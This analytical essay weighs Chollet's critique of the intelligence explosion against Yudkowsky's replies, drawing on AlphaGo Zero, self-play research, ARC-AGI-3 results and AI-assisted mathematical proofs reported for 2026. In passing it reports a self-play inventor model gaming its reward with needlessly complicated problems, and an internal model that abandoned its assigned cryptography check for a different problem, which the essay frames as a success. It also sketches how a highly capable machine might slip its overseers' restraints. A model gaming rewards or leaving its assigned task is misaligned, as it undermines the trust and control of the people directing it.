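Yudkowsky says in his reply for MIRI that even if von Neumann had achieved nothing special, that would not tell us what a much better brain could do, because human brains are too alike. Nobody has ever had a brain 100 times the normal size, or one that ran 10,000 times faster.

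He also argues that a genius could not be born with a complex new mental ability that other people lack. Suppose an ability needs ten genes, each useless without the other nine, and half the population carries each gene. If people inherit the genes independently, the chance of having all ten is ½ to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. The other 1,023 people get no benefit from the genes they carry, so natural selection does almost nothing to make any of them more common. If 99% of people carried each gene, about 90% would have the full set. Complex machinery can therefore be useful to a species that reproduces sexually only if nearly everyone has nearly all the parts. Such machinery evolves one useful part at a time, and each part spreads through the population before the next part comes to depend on it.

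The remaining differences between people are mostly small variations in machinery they all share. This fits geneticists' finding that thousands of gene variants are linked to intelligence test scores, each with a tiny effect.

Even if each gene has only a small effect on intelligence, the limit can be far above the best human. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 genes affect intelligence equally, each comes in a good and a bad version, and a person has an even chance of getting either. The average person would have 500 good versions, with a standard deviation of about 16. The luckiest of eight billion people would have about 600, far short of the possible 1,000. In reality the effects would surely stop adding up long before 1,000, since a change that helps an ordinary brain may do nothing for an unusual one, or harm it, but the best person alive would still be a bad guide to the limit.

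Yudkowsky also asks why the cleverest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets doesn't prove that no human can walk on the Moon. Natasha, an unusually clever chimpanzee at a sanctuary in Uganda, did so well on a battery of tests that Esther Herrmann and Josep Call discussed her in a 2012 paper on whether there are geniuses among apes. She had escaped from her enclosure by throwing branches at the electric fence until it stopped sparking. An observer who had seen only chimpanzees might have concluded that exceptional intelligence lets an animal escape from an enclosure but not do much more.

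Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale of intelligence doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument, which depends only on the claim that differences within one species are a poor guide to what another kind of mind can do.

Chollet goes too far, though, when he says he sees no strong evidence in von Neumann's record. Differences between people are some evidence about what more intelligence would bring, at least slightly beyond the human range. If the top 1 in 10,000 had done no better than the top 1 in 100, that would have supported Chollet's view, so the fact that they did better should count slightly against it. Either result would be only weak evidence about a brain 100 times as large.

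### Kasparov versus the World

Kasparov's game against the online crowd began in June 1999, when he was world chess champion. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had a day per move. Four young players recommended moves for the World team, which chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

Yudkowsky notes the crowd's poor coordination, but he also stresses that one somewhat more talented and practised brain was enough to win. Both sides had the same chess books, and the World team could use computers, so a better environment can't easily explain the result.

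The crowd did much better than the result suggests. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, and he later admitted reading the team's public discussions. Its most influential adviser, Irina Krush, was 15 and played far below his level, but with volunteers checking her ideas around the clock, she helped the team hold him off for months. Towards the end, one of her recommendations reached the website too late, and the voters chose a weaker move. The game illustrates how much organisation can add to ordinary ability, and how much a group can lose when it communicates badly.

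### Intelligence and power

Chollet argued that people with exceptional brains generally neither solve great problems nor control events. The record at least partly contradicts the first claim, but he seems largely right about the second.

The sociologist Tarmo Strenze's large review of earlier studies found that intelligence test scores had a correlation of only about 0.2 with income, compared with more than 0.5 with education. Differences in scores therefore account for about 4% of the variation in income. Boaz Barak mentions William James Sidis, who entered Harvard at 11, then spent most of his adult life in minor clerical jobs and wrote a book about collecting tram tickets. Von Neumann had far more influence, as an adviser to the American government and a member of its Atomic Energy Commission. He favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal, but the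 government did not do so. Kasparov tried to stand for president of Russia in 2007 but gave up because nobody would rent his supporters a large enough hall for the meeting the law required.

Power over other people takes money, allies, an official position, luck and a desire for power. Terman and Oden noted that many of their subjects preferred a contented life in obscurity. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* doubts that such limits carry over to machines, because social class doesn't apply to a computer and motivation, if somebody built it in, would count as part of its intelligence. That would remove some of the obstacles, but a machine would still need other people's money, equipment or cooperation. By late 2026 AI systems had proved famous conjectures without gaining authority over anybody as a result.

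Chollet remarks that intelligence is not a superpower. Yudkowsky replies by pointing to everything humans have made that no other animal could understand. Humans have enormous power over chimpanzees, but von Neumann had no such power over his colleagues, perhaps because they were nearly as clever as he was and could see what he was doing. People trying to restrain a much more capable machine might not have that advantage. They might also give it money and equipment for ordinary business reasons, long before it had to persuade or outwit anyone to get them.

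## Machines that learned Go from the rules alone

Every child has to learn what earlier generations worked out, and few people would get far without that help. This is true of Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the one who surrounds more territory wins. People have played it for thousands of years, and professionals usually start as children, with strong teachers and collections of old games to study.

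DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, first trained its program AlphaGo on records of expert human games. AlphaGo then improved through self-play, meaning games against copies of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. In October 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The new program learned without any human games.

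### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network, which evaluates a position in a single pass, with a search through possible future moves. It improves by repeating five steps.

1. The network takes in the board and gives each possible move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win. Its settings are random at first, so its early suggestions are worthless.
2. Before each move, the search tries out 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It favours moves that the network recommends, moves that have turned out well so far and moves it has seldom tried.
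3. The program plays a move that the search examined often, then does the same for the other side until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions move closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

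The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests, so the network has a somewhat stronger player to imitate. As the network improves, the search starts from better suggestions and gets stronger too.

| Training | Games of self-play | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4.9 million | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| 40 days, with a larger network | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online |

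Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It was stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting what people would play, but within 24 hours the network that learned from its own games was beating it. The two networks differed in their surroundings, since only the losing one had a large store of human knowledge to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, a simple kind of chase across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

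### A culture replaced by practice

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky writes that no human, not even von Neumann, could have reinvented Go alone and then beaten the world's masters. AlphaGo Zero did so in three days, so human limits are a poor guide to a machine's limits. He sees no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" couldn't overtake people in the same way at reasoning or scientific research. He adds that humanity also had to teach itself, because "we didn't learn from aliens".

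AlphaGo Zero refutes the idea that high ability always requires an inherited culture, but it replaced that culture with 4.9 million games of practice. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. That makes AlphaGo Zero a very poor learner by Chollet's later definition of intelligence, though this may not matter in practice if a machine can play them all in three days.

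The program also depended on human culture outside Go. Its designers took the network's structure from image-recognition research and tuned the search using an earlier run. Chollet can fairly say that civilisation built AlphaGo Zero, though nobody had to teach the program how to play well.

### What the rules of Go supply

A sceptic can answer that Go is an unusually good environment for learning. Its rules determine exactly what the board will look like after any move, so a program can simulate the game perfectly. The rules also produce a clear winner. In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner.

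The program depended heavily on its simulator. Silver and colleagues rated the finished version at 5,185 on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without looking ahead, the same network rated only 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Most of the program's superhuman strength therefore came from simulating possible moves, which requires knowing what each move would lead to.

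DeepMind partly answered this objection in 2019 with MuZero, a program that learned its own model of how a game works and used that model, instead of the rules, to look ahead. It still matched the earlier programs at Go and chess. But it learned from millions of games in which the real rules determined what happened and who won, so it still needed a fast and reliable environment to practise in.

A one-player version of Go, imagined in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), shows how much the opponent matters. The player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible, and the best solution is to line the edge of the board. A learner that has found this solution has nothing left to learn, however good its brain is. Adding a second player with white stones turns this trivial puzzle into a game that people have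 studied for millennia.

Researchers were building ever richer simulated worlds to train AI systems, but each system stopped improving once it had mastered its world. Someone then had to design another, which is about as much work as designing a video game. Leibo and colleagues, who also worked at DeepMind, called this need for a steady supply of interesting new environments the "problem problem".

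Competition can solve this problem, because each player's improvement gives the other a new challenge. Leibo and colleagues think nature solves it the same way. For example, early photosynthesising organisms added oxygen to the air, which later species had to adapt to or could exploit.

Competition doesn't always lead to progress, though. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches to paper to beat rock then loses to scissors, and has to go back to rock to beat that. Programs that forget how to beat their earlier versions can cycle in the same way, so designers often make them play many old versions as well as the latest. Silver and colleagues saw no such cycles in AlphaGo Zero.

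Self-play can also leave a program with weaknesses that nobody notices. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned mainly through self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by luring it into losing a large ring of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a similar program. KataGo had played millions of games, but its opponents were copies of itself and rarely posed this problem.

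Like Chollet's argument, the problem problem implies that the supply of challenges can limit a mind, but it doesn't imply that the limit lies near the human level. Two of the four people who described it, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.). *From AGI to ASI* suggests that AI could get past a shortage of good training data fairly smoothly by generating its own experience, in simulations and in the real world.

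### Bigger networks in richer and poorer worlds

DeepMind tried to overcome the shortage of training problems by having software generate them. In 2021 it introduced XLand, a large family of simulated three-dimensional worlds with automatically generated terrain, objects and goals. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes how DeepMind trained a system called AdA in an expanded version with more than 10^40 possible tasks. During training, software selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA at that point.

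In one test task, AdA has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one. Under two hidden rules, bringing certain objects together either produces the cube or destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA gets several attempts at the task and has to find the right combination by experiment.

On 30 tasks like this, all written by people and new to AdA, it improved between attempts about as fast as human players did. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. One task that people could solve and AdA couldn't required using one object as a tool to push another. That situation was extremely rare in XLand, so the failure fits Chollet's view that a mind is good at the problems its environment has given it.

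The team also varied the range of tasks and the size of the network, measured by its number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the critique, and nobody could vary human brains and childhoods in the same way.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks with 23 million and 75 million parameters on either 200 million or 25 billion tasks. Networks of both sizes did better on new tasks after training on the larger set, and the larger network gained more.

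Another experiment varied how different the tasks were. Some networks trained in 4,000 worlds with varied terrain. Others trained in a single empty room with 5,000 arrangements of objects, so they had at least as many tasks. Both groups had the same kinds of goals and hidden rules.

| Size of network | Trained in an empty room | Trained in 4,000 varied worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 42 million parameters | Larger networks did better | Larger networks did better |
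| From 42 to 75 million parameters | Larger networks did worse | Larger networks still did better |

So a bigger network helped even in monotonous surroundings, but only up to a point. Beyond that point the surroundings limited performance, as they strictly did in the earlier two-input illustration. Making the network bigger still even made it perform worse, perhaps because it overfitted to the few situations it had encountered.

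This supports Chollet's general claim that poor surroundings can make a better brain useless, but not his claim about the present. The same increase in size that was useless in the empty room was useful in 4,000 simple simulated worlds, and the real world is far more varied than those. Anyone who thinks today's surroundings are like the empty room would need to explain why.

The experiment has an important flaw. Each network began its training by imitating a teacher, another network that had already trained on such tasks. The networks in the empty room had a different teacher from the others, so the Adaptive Agents Team can't separate the effect of the worlds from the effect of the teachers. A network's size is also only one aspect of how good a brain it is.

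A network that first learned from a teacher network of the same size ended up much better than the teacher would have been with the same total amount of practice. A third generation improved again, but by less. A network can therefore benefit from what an earlier one learned, which is a simple form of the cultural inheritance that AlphaGo Zero did not have.

Larger networks also get less practice from the same amount of computing. When the team gave every network the same total, the smallest trained for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion. A mid-sized network, with 57 million parameters, performed best. Part of this may be due to inefficient software, but a bigger brain is clearly no advantage if it leaves no time for practice.

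### Language models that set their own problems

Designers had to build XLand before software could fill it with tasks. A language model can write problems in words or computer code, so it might be able to give itself a much wider range of tasks.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tested this with programming puzzles. A single language model plays two roles, proposer and solver. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. As solver, it has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program give a certain output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The model writes the puzzles and the computer checks the answers, so no human needs to do either.

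The proposer gets no reward for a puzzle that the solver always or never solves. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so it gets 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two out of eight attempts. This reward serves the same purpose as a well-matched opponent in Go, because the proposer has to make harder puzzles as the solver improves.

Zhao and colleagues gave a model with seven billion parameters only one example, a program that returns its input. After training, the model's average score on standard tests of mathematics and programming rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15 points, even though it had trained only on programs. Its average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, though the comparable models had trained on thousands of problems chosen by people.

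"Zero" is misleading, however, because the model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing and code before it began to train on puzzles it generated itself, whereas AlphaGo Zero began with random moves.

Larger models gained more from the same method.

| Parameters | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| 3 billion | 5.7 points |
| 7 billion | 10.2 points |
| 14 billion | 13.2 points |

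The smallest model seemed to stop improving at the puzzles after about 200 rounds of training, while the other two continued. The same computer checked all three models' answers, but a larger model can also write better puzzles. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's side, since the larger models seem to have improved their own environment. The base model's family also matters. A model from a different family, Llama, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a method that used human problems.

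Later researchers extended the idea beyond puzzles. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a system called Agent0 invents tasks that require tools. In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported that SIMA 2, a game-playing system based on a language model, could improve by practising in virtual worlds that another AI model had generated.

### Why the gains level off

Most models that set their own problems soon stop improving, though in principle they could improve forever. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that stagnation sets in early in training. It suggests that this happens because there are no fixed rules for checking a question in ordinary language, whereas the rules of a game restrict what a player can do.

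*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied a longer run in detail. The model had to prove 3,323 mathematical statements, from school to undergraduate level, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. One copy of the model invented practice problems and another tried to solve them.

The inventor got the most reward for problems that were hard but solvable, and it learned to meet that standard by making problems pointlessly complicated. Eventually more than 80% of its problems required proving a statement of the form "A or B", compared with fewer than 10% of the original statements, and their conclusions were almost ten times as long as the originals. The solver had plenty of problems to practise on but learned little from them.

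Bailey and colleagues compared several remedies. When the inventor never saw the target statements, the solver did no better than if it had practised on the targets alone. When the inventor saw the targets but couldn't learn, the solver soon mastered all the problems it invented. This is a small-scale example of the problem problem. The best method was to show the inventor an unsolved target, ask it for an easier related problem, and have another copy of the model mark down irrelevant or messy suggestions.

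After 200 rounds of this, a model with seven billion parameters could prove more of the statements than a related model almost 100 times its size. The comparison isn't fair, because the small model had practised on the same statements and the large one had only four attempts at each. But it does show that a good supply of problems can make up for a large difference in size.

It is also unclear whether such training teaches anything new. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research suggesting that practice with checkable answers mostly makes a model more reliable at reasoning it could already sometimes produce. Bailey and colleagues have some evidence that this is not a general limit. The best method solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 statements in their study that ordinary practice never solved, though with about twice as many attempts.

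Other research suggests that an outside check matters. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studied models that write programs and predict what the programs will print. When nothing stopped faulty tasks from entering the training, performance collapsed and never recovered, whatever reward the model was earning. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a newer method of valuing each invented problem by whether practising it would also help the model with a fixed set of outside problems.

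The most successful of these systems make most of their own problems, but something outside them keeps the problems useful. In Go the rules are enough, because winning at Go is the whole aim. For a model meant to become good at mathematics in general, no such rule determines which of the infinitely many true statements are worth proving.

### Learning unfamiliar games

AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to master one set of rules. ARC-AGI-3, a test that Chollet and his colleagues launched in March 2026, comes closer to measuring intelligence as he defines it. A system plays a series of small puzzle games without instructions and has to discover how each game works and what the goal is. The score depends on how few actions the system needs compared with people.

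The latest results depend heavily on the software around the model, which determines what the model remembers and which tools it can use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a simple example. The usual test setup discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Keeping that reasoning, and condensing it when it grew too long, tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With the new settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

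NVIDIA (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 inside a larger system, AVO, that manages long tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's score in ARC Prize's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward its own notes. EconoTimes (2026) also gives GPT-6 Astra's score in another setup, called a Provider Adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results the organisers announced on 4 December.

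| System | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Model alone | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Inside NVIDIA's AVO | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| Tufa Labs, winner of the 2026 contest | Open-source system that runs offline | 72.56% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

The rows come from different organisations and conditions, so the safest comparisons are between two scores for the same model. Those comparisons support Chollet's emphasis on environment. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30% to 100% with no change to its network, and using a moderately better network in the old setup might have raised the score much less.

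Better memory and task management were enough to remove this bottleneck, and engineers supplied both within months of the test's launch. The same results weaken the claim that machines can learn only through endless repetition, since these systems worked out new games as they played. But the systems had already had a vast amount of training, which counts against them under Chollet's definition.

Chollet now argues that human learning is already close to the best possible. A perfect score can't show whether he is right, because the test uses human performance as its standard. A system that learned ten times as efficiently as people would get the same 100% as one that only matched them.

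### When a mind can make its own problems

A mind can supply its own problems when it can check its answers without testing them in the world, and when the practice resembles the skill it is trying to learn. Go fully meets both conditions. Programming and formal mathematics meet the first, because a computer can run a program or check a proof, but someone or something still has to judge which problems are worthwhile. People have mostly done this so far, by choosing the targets. The experiments with Lean suggest that a model can take over some of that judgement once it has targets.

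In medicine, unlike Go, an AI can't learn everything it needs from self-play. It could simulate a million patients and practise treating them, but they would respond to drugs however the simulation assumed. If the simulation was wrong about how the liver breaks down a certain drug, more practice would only make the AI better at treating simulated patients. It could find the error only by testing the drug on cells, animals or real patients, which takes time. A more intelligent AI might need fewer experiments, but self-play couldn't replace them all.

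The same is true of anything that depends on facts outside the rules, such as what customers will buy or how a foreign government will react to a threat. Chollet's bottleneck is real in those cases, but its size varies by field. It should be smallest in mathematics, where a mind needs little from the world beyond time to think and a way to check its proofs.

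## Mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

In 2026, mathematics came close to providing the test the critique needs, which is to put a new kind of mind in the same environment. The famous open problems and the literature about them had been in print for decades, and generations of mathematicians had worked on them. After AI systems began working on them too, several were solved within months. If the environment strictly limited what any mind could solve, adding AI systems should have made no difference.

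AI systems made little difference at first. In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs, on 67 math problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have found any one of the improvements in a few months.

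Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recounts that an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. Scott Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, lists some of ten problems that an OpenAI model had solved by August. One concerned games whose players share quantum entanglement. Aaronson's colleague Henry Yuen, who had worked on it as a student, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he spent a couple of years on the problem and that it led to some of his proudest work.

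### Two hypotheses about the limits of algorithms

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, or a trillion steps for a million. A related problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two places in a network, and its textbook method takes about n³ steps for n places. Decades of work had produced only small savings that left the exponents at 2 and 3. Many computer scientists came to assume that nobody could lower them, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

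*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP, which refutes both hypotheses. The new method has no practical benefit for now. Even without its enormous overheads, it would halve the running time of 3SUM only for lists of more than 10^376 numbers.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm, which works in three steps.

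1. Known translations turn both problems into a question about multiplying two tables of numbers. One table has N rows and D columns, the other has D rows and N columns, and D is far smaller than N. The product has N² entries, but only some of them are wanted.
2. In 1981 Arnold Schönhage found a way to compute two small products of tables at once with only ten multiplications. Don Coppersmith applied this trick repeatedly in 1982, cutting big tables into smaller and smaller blocks. The calculation branches like a tree, with single multiplications at the tips, and produces the whole product in little more than N² steps.
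3. Claude's algorithm skips every branch that leads only to unwanted entries.

It isn't obvious that skipping branches saves much, because each entry depends on many tips. But different entries turn out to share most of their tips. Suppose D is 2^18, or about 262,000, and one entry in 512 is wanted. Computing the wanted entries one at a time takes about 512 × N² multiplications, and computing the whole product takes at least N² steps. The wanted entries together need only about half of N² tips. (This leaves out factors that grow slowly with D, which would swamp the saving at this size.)

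Nearly everything the algorithm needed had been in print for years.

| Ingredient | Available since |
|---|---|
| Schönhage's ten multiplications | 1981 |
| Coppersmith's repeated use of them | 1982 |
| Translation of 3SUM into the table problem | 2010–2016 |
| Translation of shortest paths into the table problem | 2020 |
| Skipping the unneeded branches of Coppersmith's method | 2026 |

Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams were about as well placed as anyone to combine them. Both helped to set the current record for fast matrix multiplication, and Vassilevska Williams had co-written the 2020 translation. They report that they had tried similar approaches without success, using other identities, including a better-known set from 1990. They missed the answer even though they had the literature, the tools and roughly the right idea, so it is hard to see what their environment lacked.

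Nobody had asked Claude to work on this problem either. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard, and the model instead found a faster way to solve that problem. It had no human input during the session and produced 16 million tokens (words or fragments of words). That is perhaps 12 million words, which would take a person about eight months to say aloud, speaking full time. The comparison is rough because people don't think only in words, but human experts have surely spent far more than eight months on these problems. The amount of thinking therefore seems unlikely to explain the model's success.

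Anthropic showed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September. They simplified and strengthened it and worked out further consequences. Claude then verified the main results in the proof language Lean.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In one example of a unique game, many people each choose a colour under rules that link pairs of them. A rule might require Bob to choose blue if Ann chooses red, and red if she chooses green. The game is called unique because Ann's choice determines Bob's.

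If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find. A computer can try each colour for Ann and follow the rules from person to person until one of the colours works for everybody. But if at most 99% of the rules can hold, following them soon leads to a contradiction, and we can't tell which rule to ignore. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell a game in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

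The conjecture matters because many other results follow from it. One concerns splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from 1995 always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Khot and three colleagues later showed that, if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. Now that the conjecture is a theorem, no fast method can guarantee more than 87.8% unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, and few experts believe that.

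AI has thus helped to prove that, unless P = NP, no system, however intelligent, can find a fast method that guarantees 88% on this problem. In mathematics, there can be much room for improvement in finding proofs even when there is none in some of the tasks that the proofs are about.

In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra proved a weaker version of the conjecture that many saw as half of it. Scott Aaronson's October 2026 post *The Mathocalypse* reports the view of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the AI's proof uses a completely new construction rather than just finishing the 2018 argument. That makes it different from the 3SUM result, where most of the parts were old.

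### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single line. The function's zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. If he was right, a standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by not much more than the square root of x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is about 38,000 too high, while the square root of a trillion is a million.

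In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a staff member had told an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but by drawing on decades of research by mathematicians, it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account at length. The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers.

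Stepanov's argument counts points using repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, and a zero repeated ten times counts as ten. So if you can build such a polynomial with a tenfold zero at every point you want to count, there are at most ten points. The more often the zeros repeat, the tighter the limit. The argument is hard to apply to whole numbers because they have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero.

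Alpöge and Claude imitated the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand if X is a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

He says he chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. This is a less clean test of the critique than the 3SUM result, because an expert had joined since the failure in August, the model may have improved, and there was new mathematics to use. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, and ends 41 days later. Better surroundings may well have helped, then. But an AI company had supplied that improvement, which fits the possibility that capable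 minds improve their own surroundings, and the simple ceiling leaves that possibility out.

The proof is a Lean program of 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release, once several independently written checkers had accepted it. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of them checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

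Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, Kai Williams reports. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected one around 2035. The other results are harder to interpret, because AI companies choose which successes to announce, and the problems AI solves may simply be those that suit it. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that nobody can say this about the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as the warning sign to watch for.

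A human may also have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 940-page draft proof without AI. Mowshowitz describes it as far from ready and says Masullo himself acknowledges a number of problems. If Masullo can repair it, then a human brain was capable of proving the hypothesis, and AI only made the proof come sooner.

### How much the AI owed to people

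In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about AI, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that current AI could have achieved it alone. A brilliant mathematician guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean and its library, Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that hundreds, if not thousands, of people wrote over many years.

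The AI systems depended on people for more than tools. People had posed all of these problems and studied related questions. Quanta Magazine reports that 13 years before the Navier–Stokes solution, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a flow inside a cylinder that might make a simpler set of fluid equations break down. The AI systems had also learned from human writing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that language models absorb people's values from text along with their knowledge, and that this lets them focus on what is relevant. Without such guidance, Heylighen writes, any intelligence would face too many possibilities to search.

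This seems right, and it matters in mathematics because one can combine known facts in endlessly many ways, nearly all of them pointless. Claude started from centuries of decisions about which ideas are worth pursuing, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from only the rules of Go.

But most of these debts are ones that human mathematicians share.

| Feature of the AI results | Does it apply to human mathematicians? |
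|---|---|
| People had posed the problem | Yes, almost always |
| The solver had learned from human writing | Yes |
| The solver could use software and a library of proofs | Yes, both are free to download |
| Nobody needed an experiment to check the answer | Yes |
| An expert guided the work | Often, but nobody guided the 3SUM session |
| Many copies of the solver can work at once | No |

The first three rows show that AI depends on its surroundings, but not that surroundings were the bottleneck. Mathematicians had the same problems, papers and software, so a shortage of something else must explain why they failed where AI succeeded.

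The last row describes a real difference, but between minds rather than their environments. A company that runs a thousand copies of a model adds thinking without adding libraries or laboratories. If that is enough to solve old problems, then they had remained unsolved for lack of thinking.

A better sceptical argument is that the models have read so much. Heylighen calls an AI's store of knowledge "immensely greater than that of any human individual". Perhaps no mathematician had the right environment, because nobody can read everything, and AI succeeded by combining what civilisation already knew. That may explain much of the Riemann proof, which Alpöge says contains an astounding amount of mathematics. It explains less of the 3SUM result, whose human authors knew the relevant papers very well. But this explanation also makes human brains the bottleneck, because the papers were available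 to everyone and absorbing them all depends on the reader's abilities.

The strict form of the critique is therefore wrong in mathematics. The best human performance was well below what was possible with the knowledge people already had. The proofs of 2026 establish only a minimum size for this gap, so its full size is still unknown. They also don't refute Chollet's newer argument about learning efficiency, because Claude had read far more mathematics than any person could.

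### Proofs that nobody understands

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because the real goal is understanding and solving a problem is only a proxy for it.

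Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that this version passed 250,000 pages before Alpöge dismissed it as an "unreadable travesty of slop". Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because proving it would require a new kind of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. The proof may well contain such ideas, but people will have to extract them.

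In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis says he considers his best contribution to be a new language, including two definitions, rather than the theorem it allowed him to prove. A proof checker can't measure the value of a definition, and a company looking for famous results has little reason to develop a good one.

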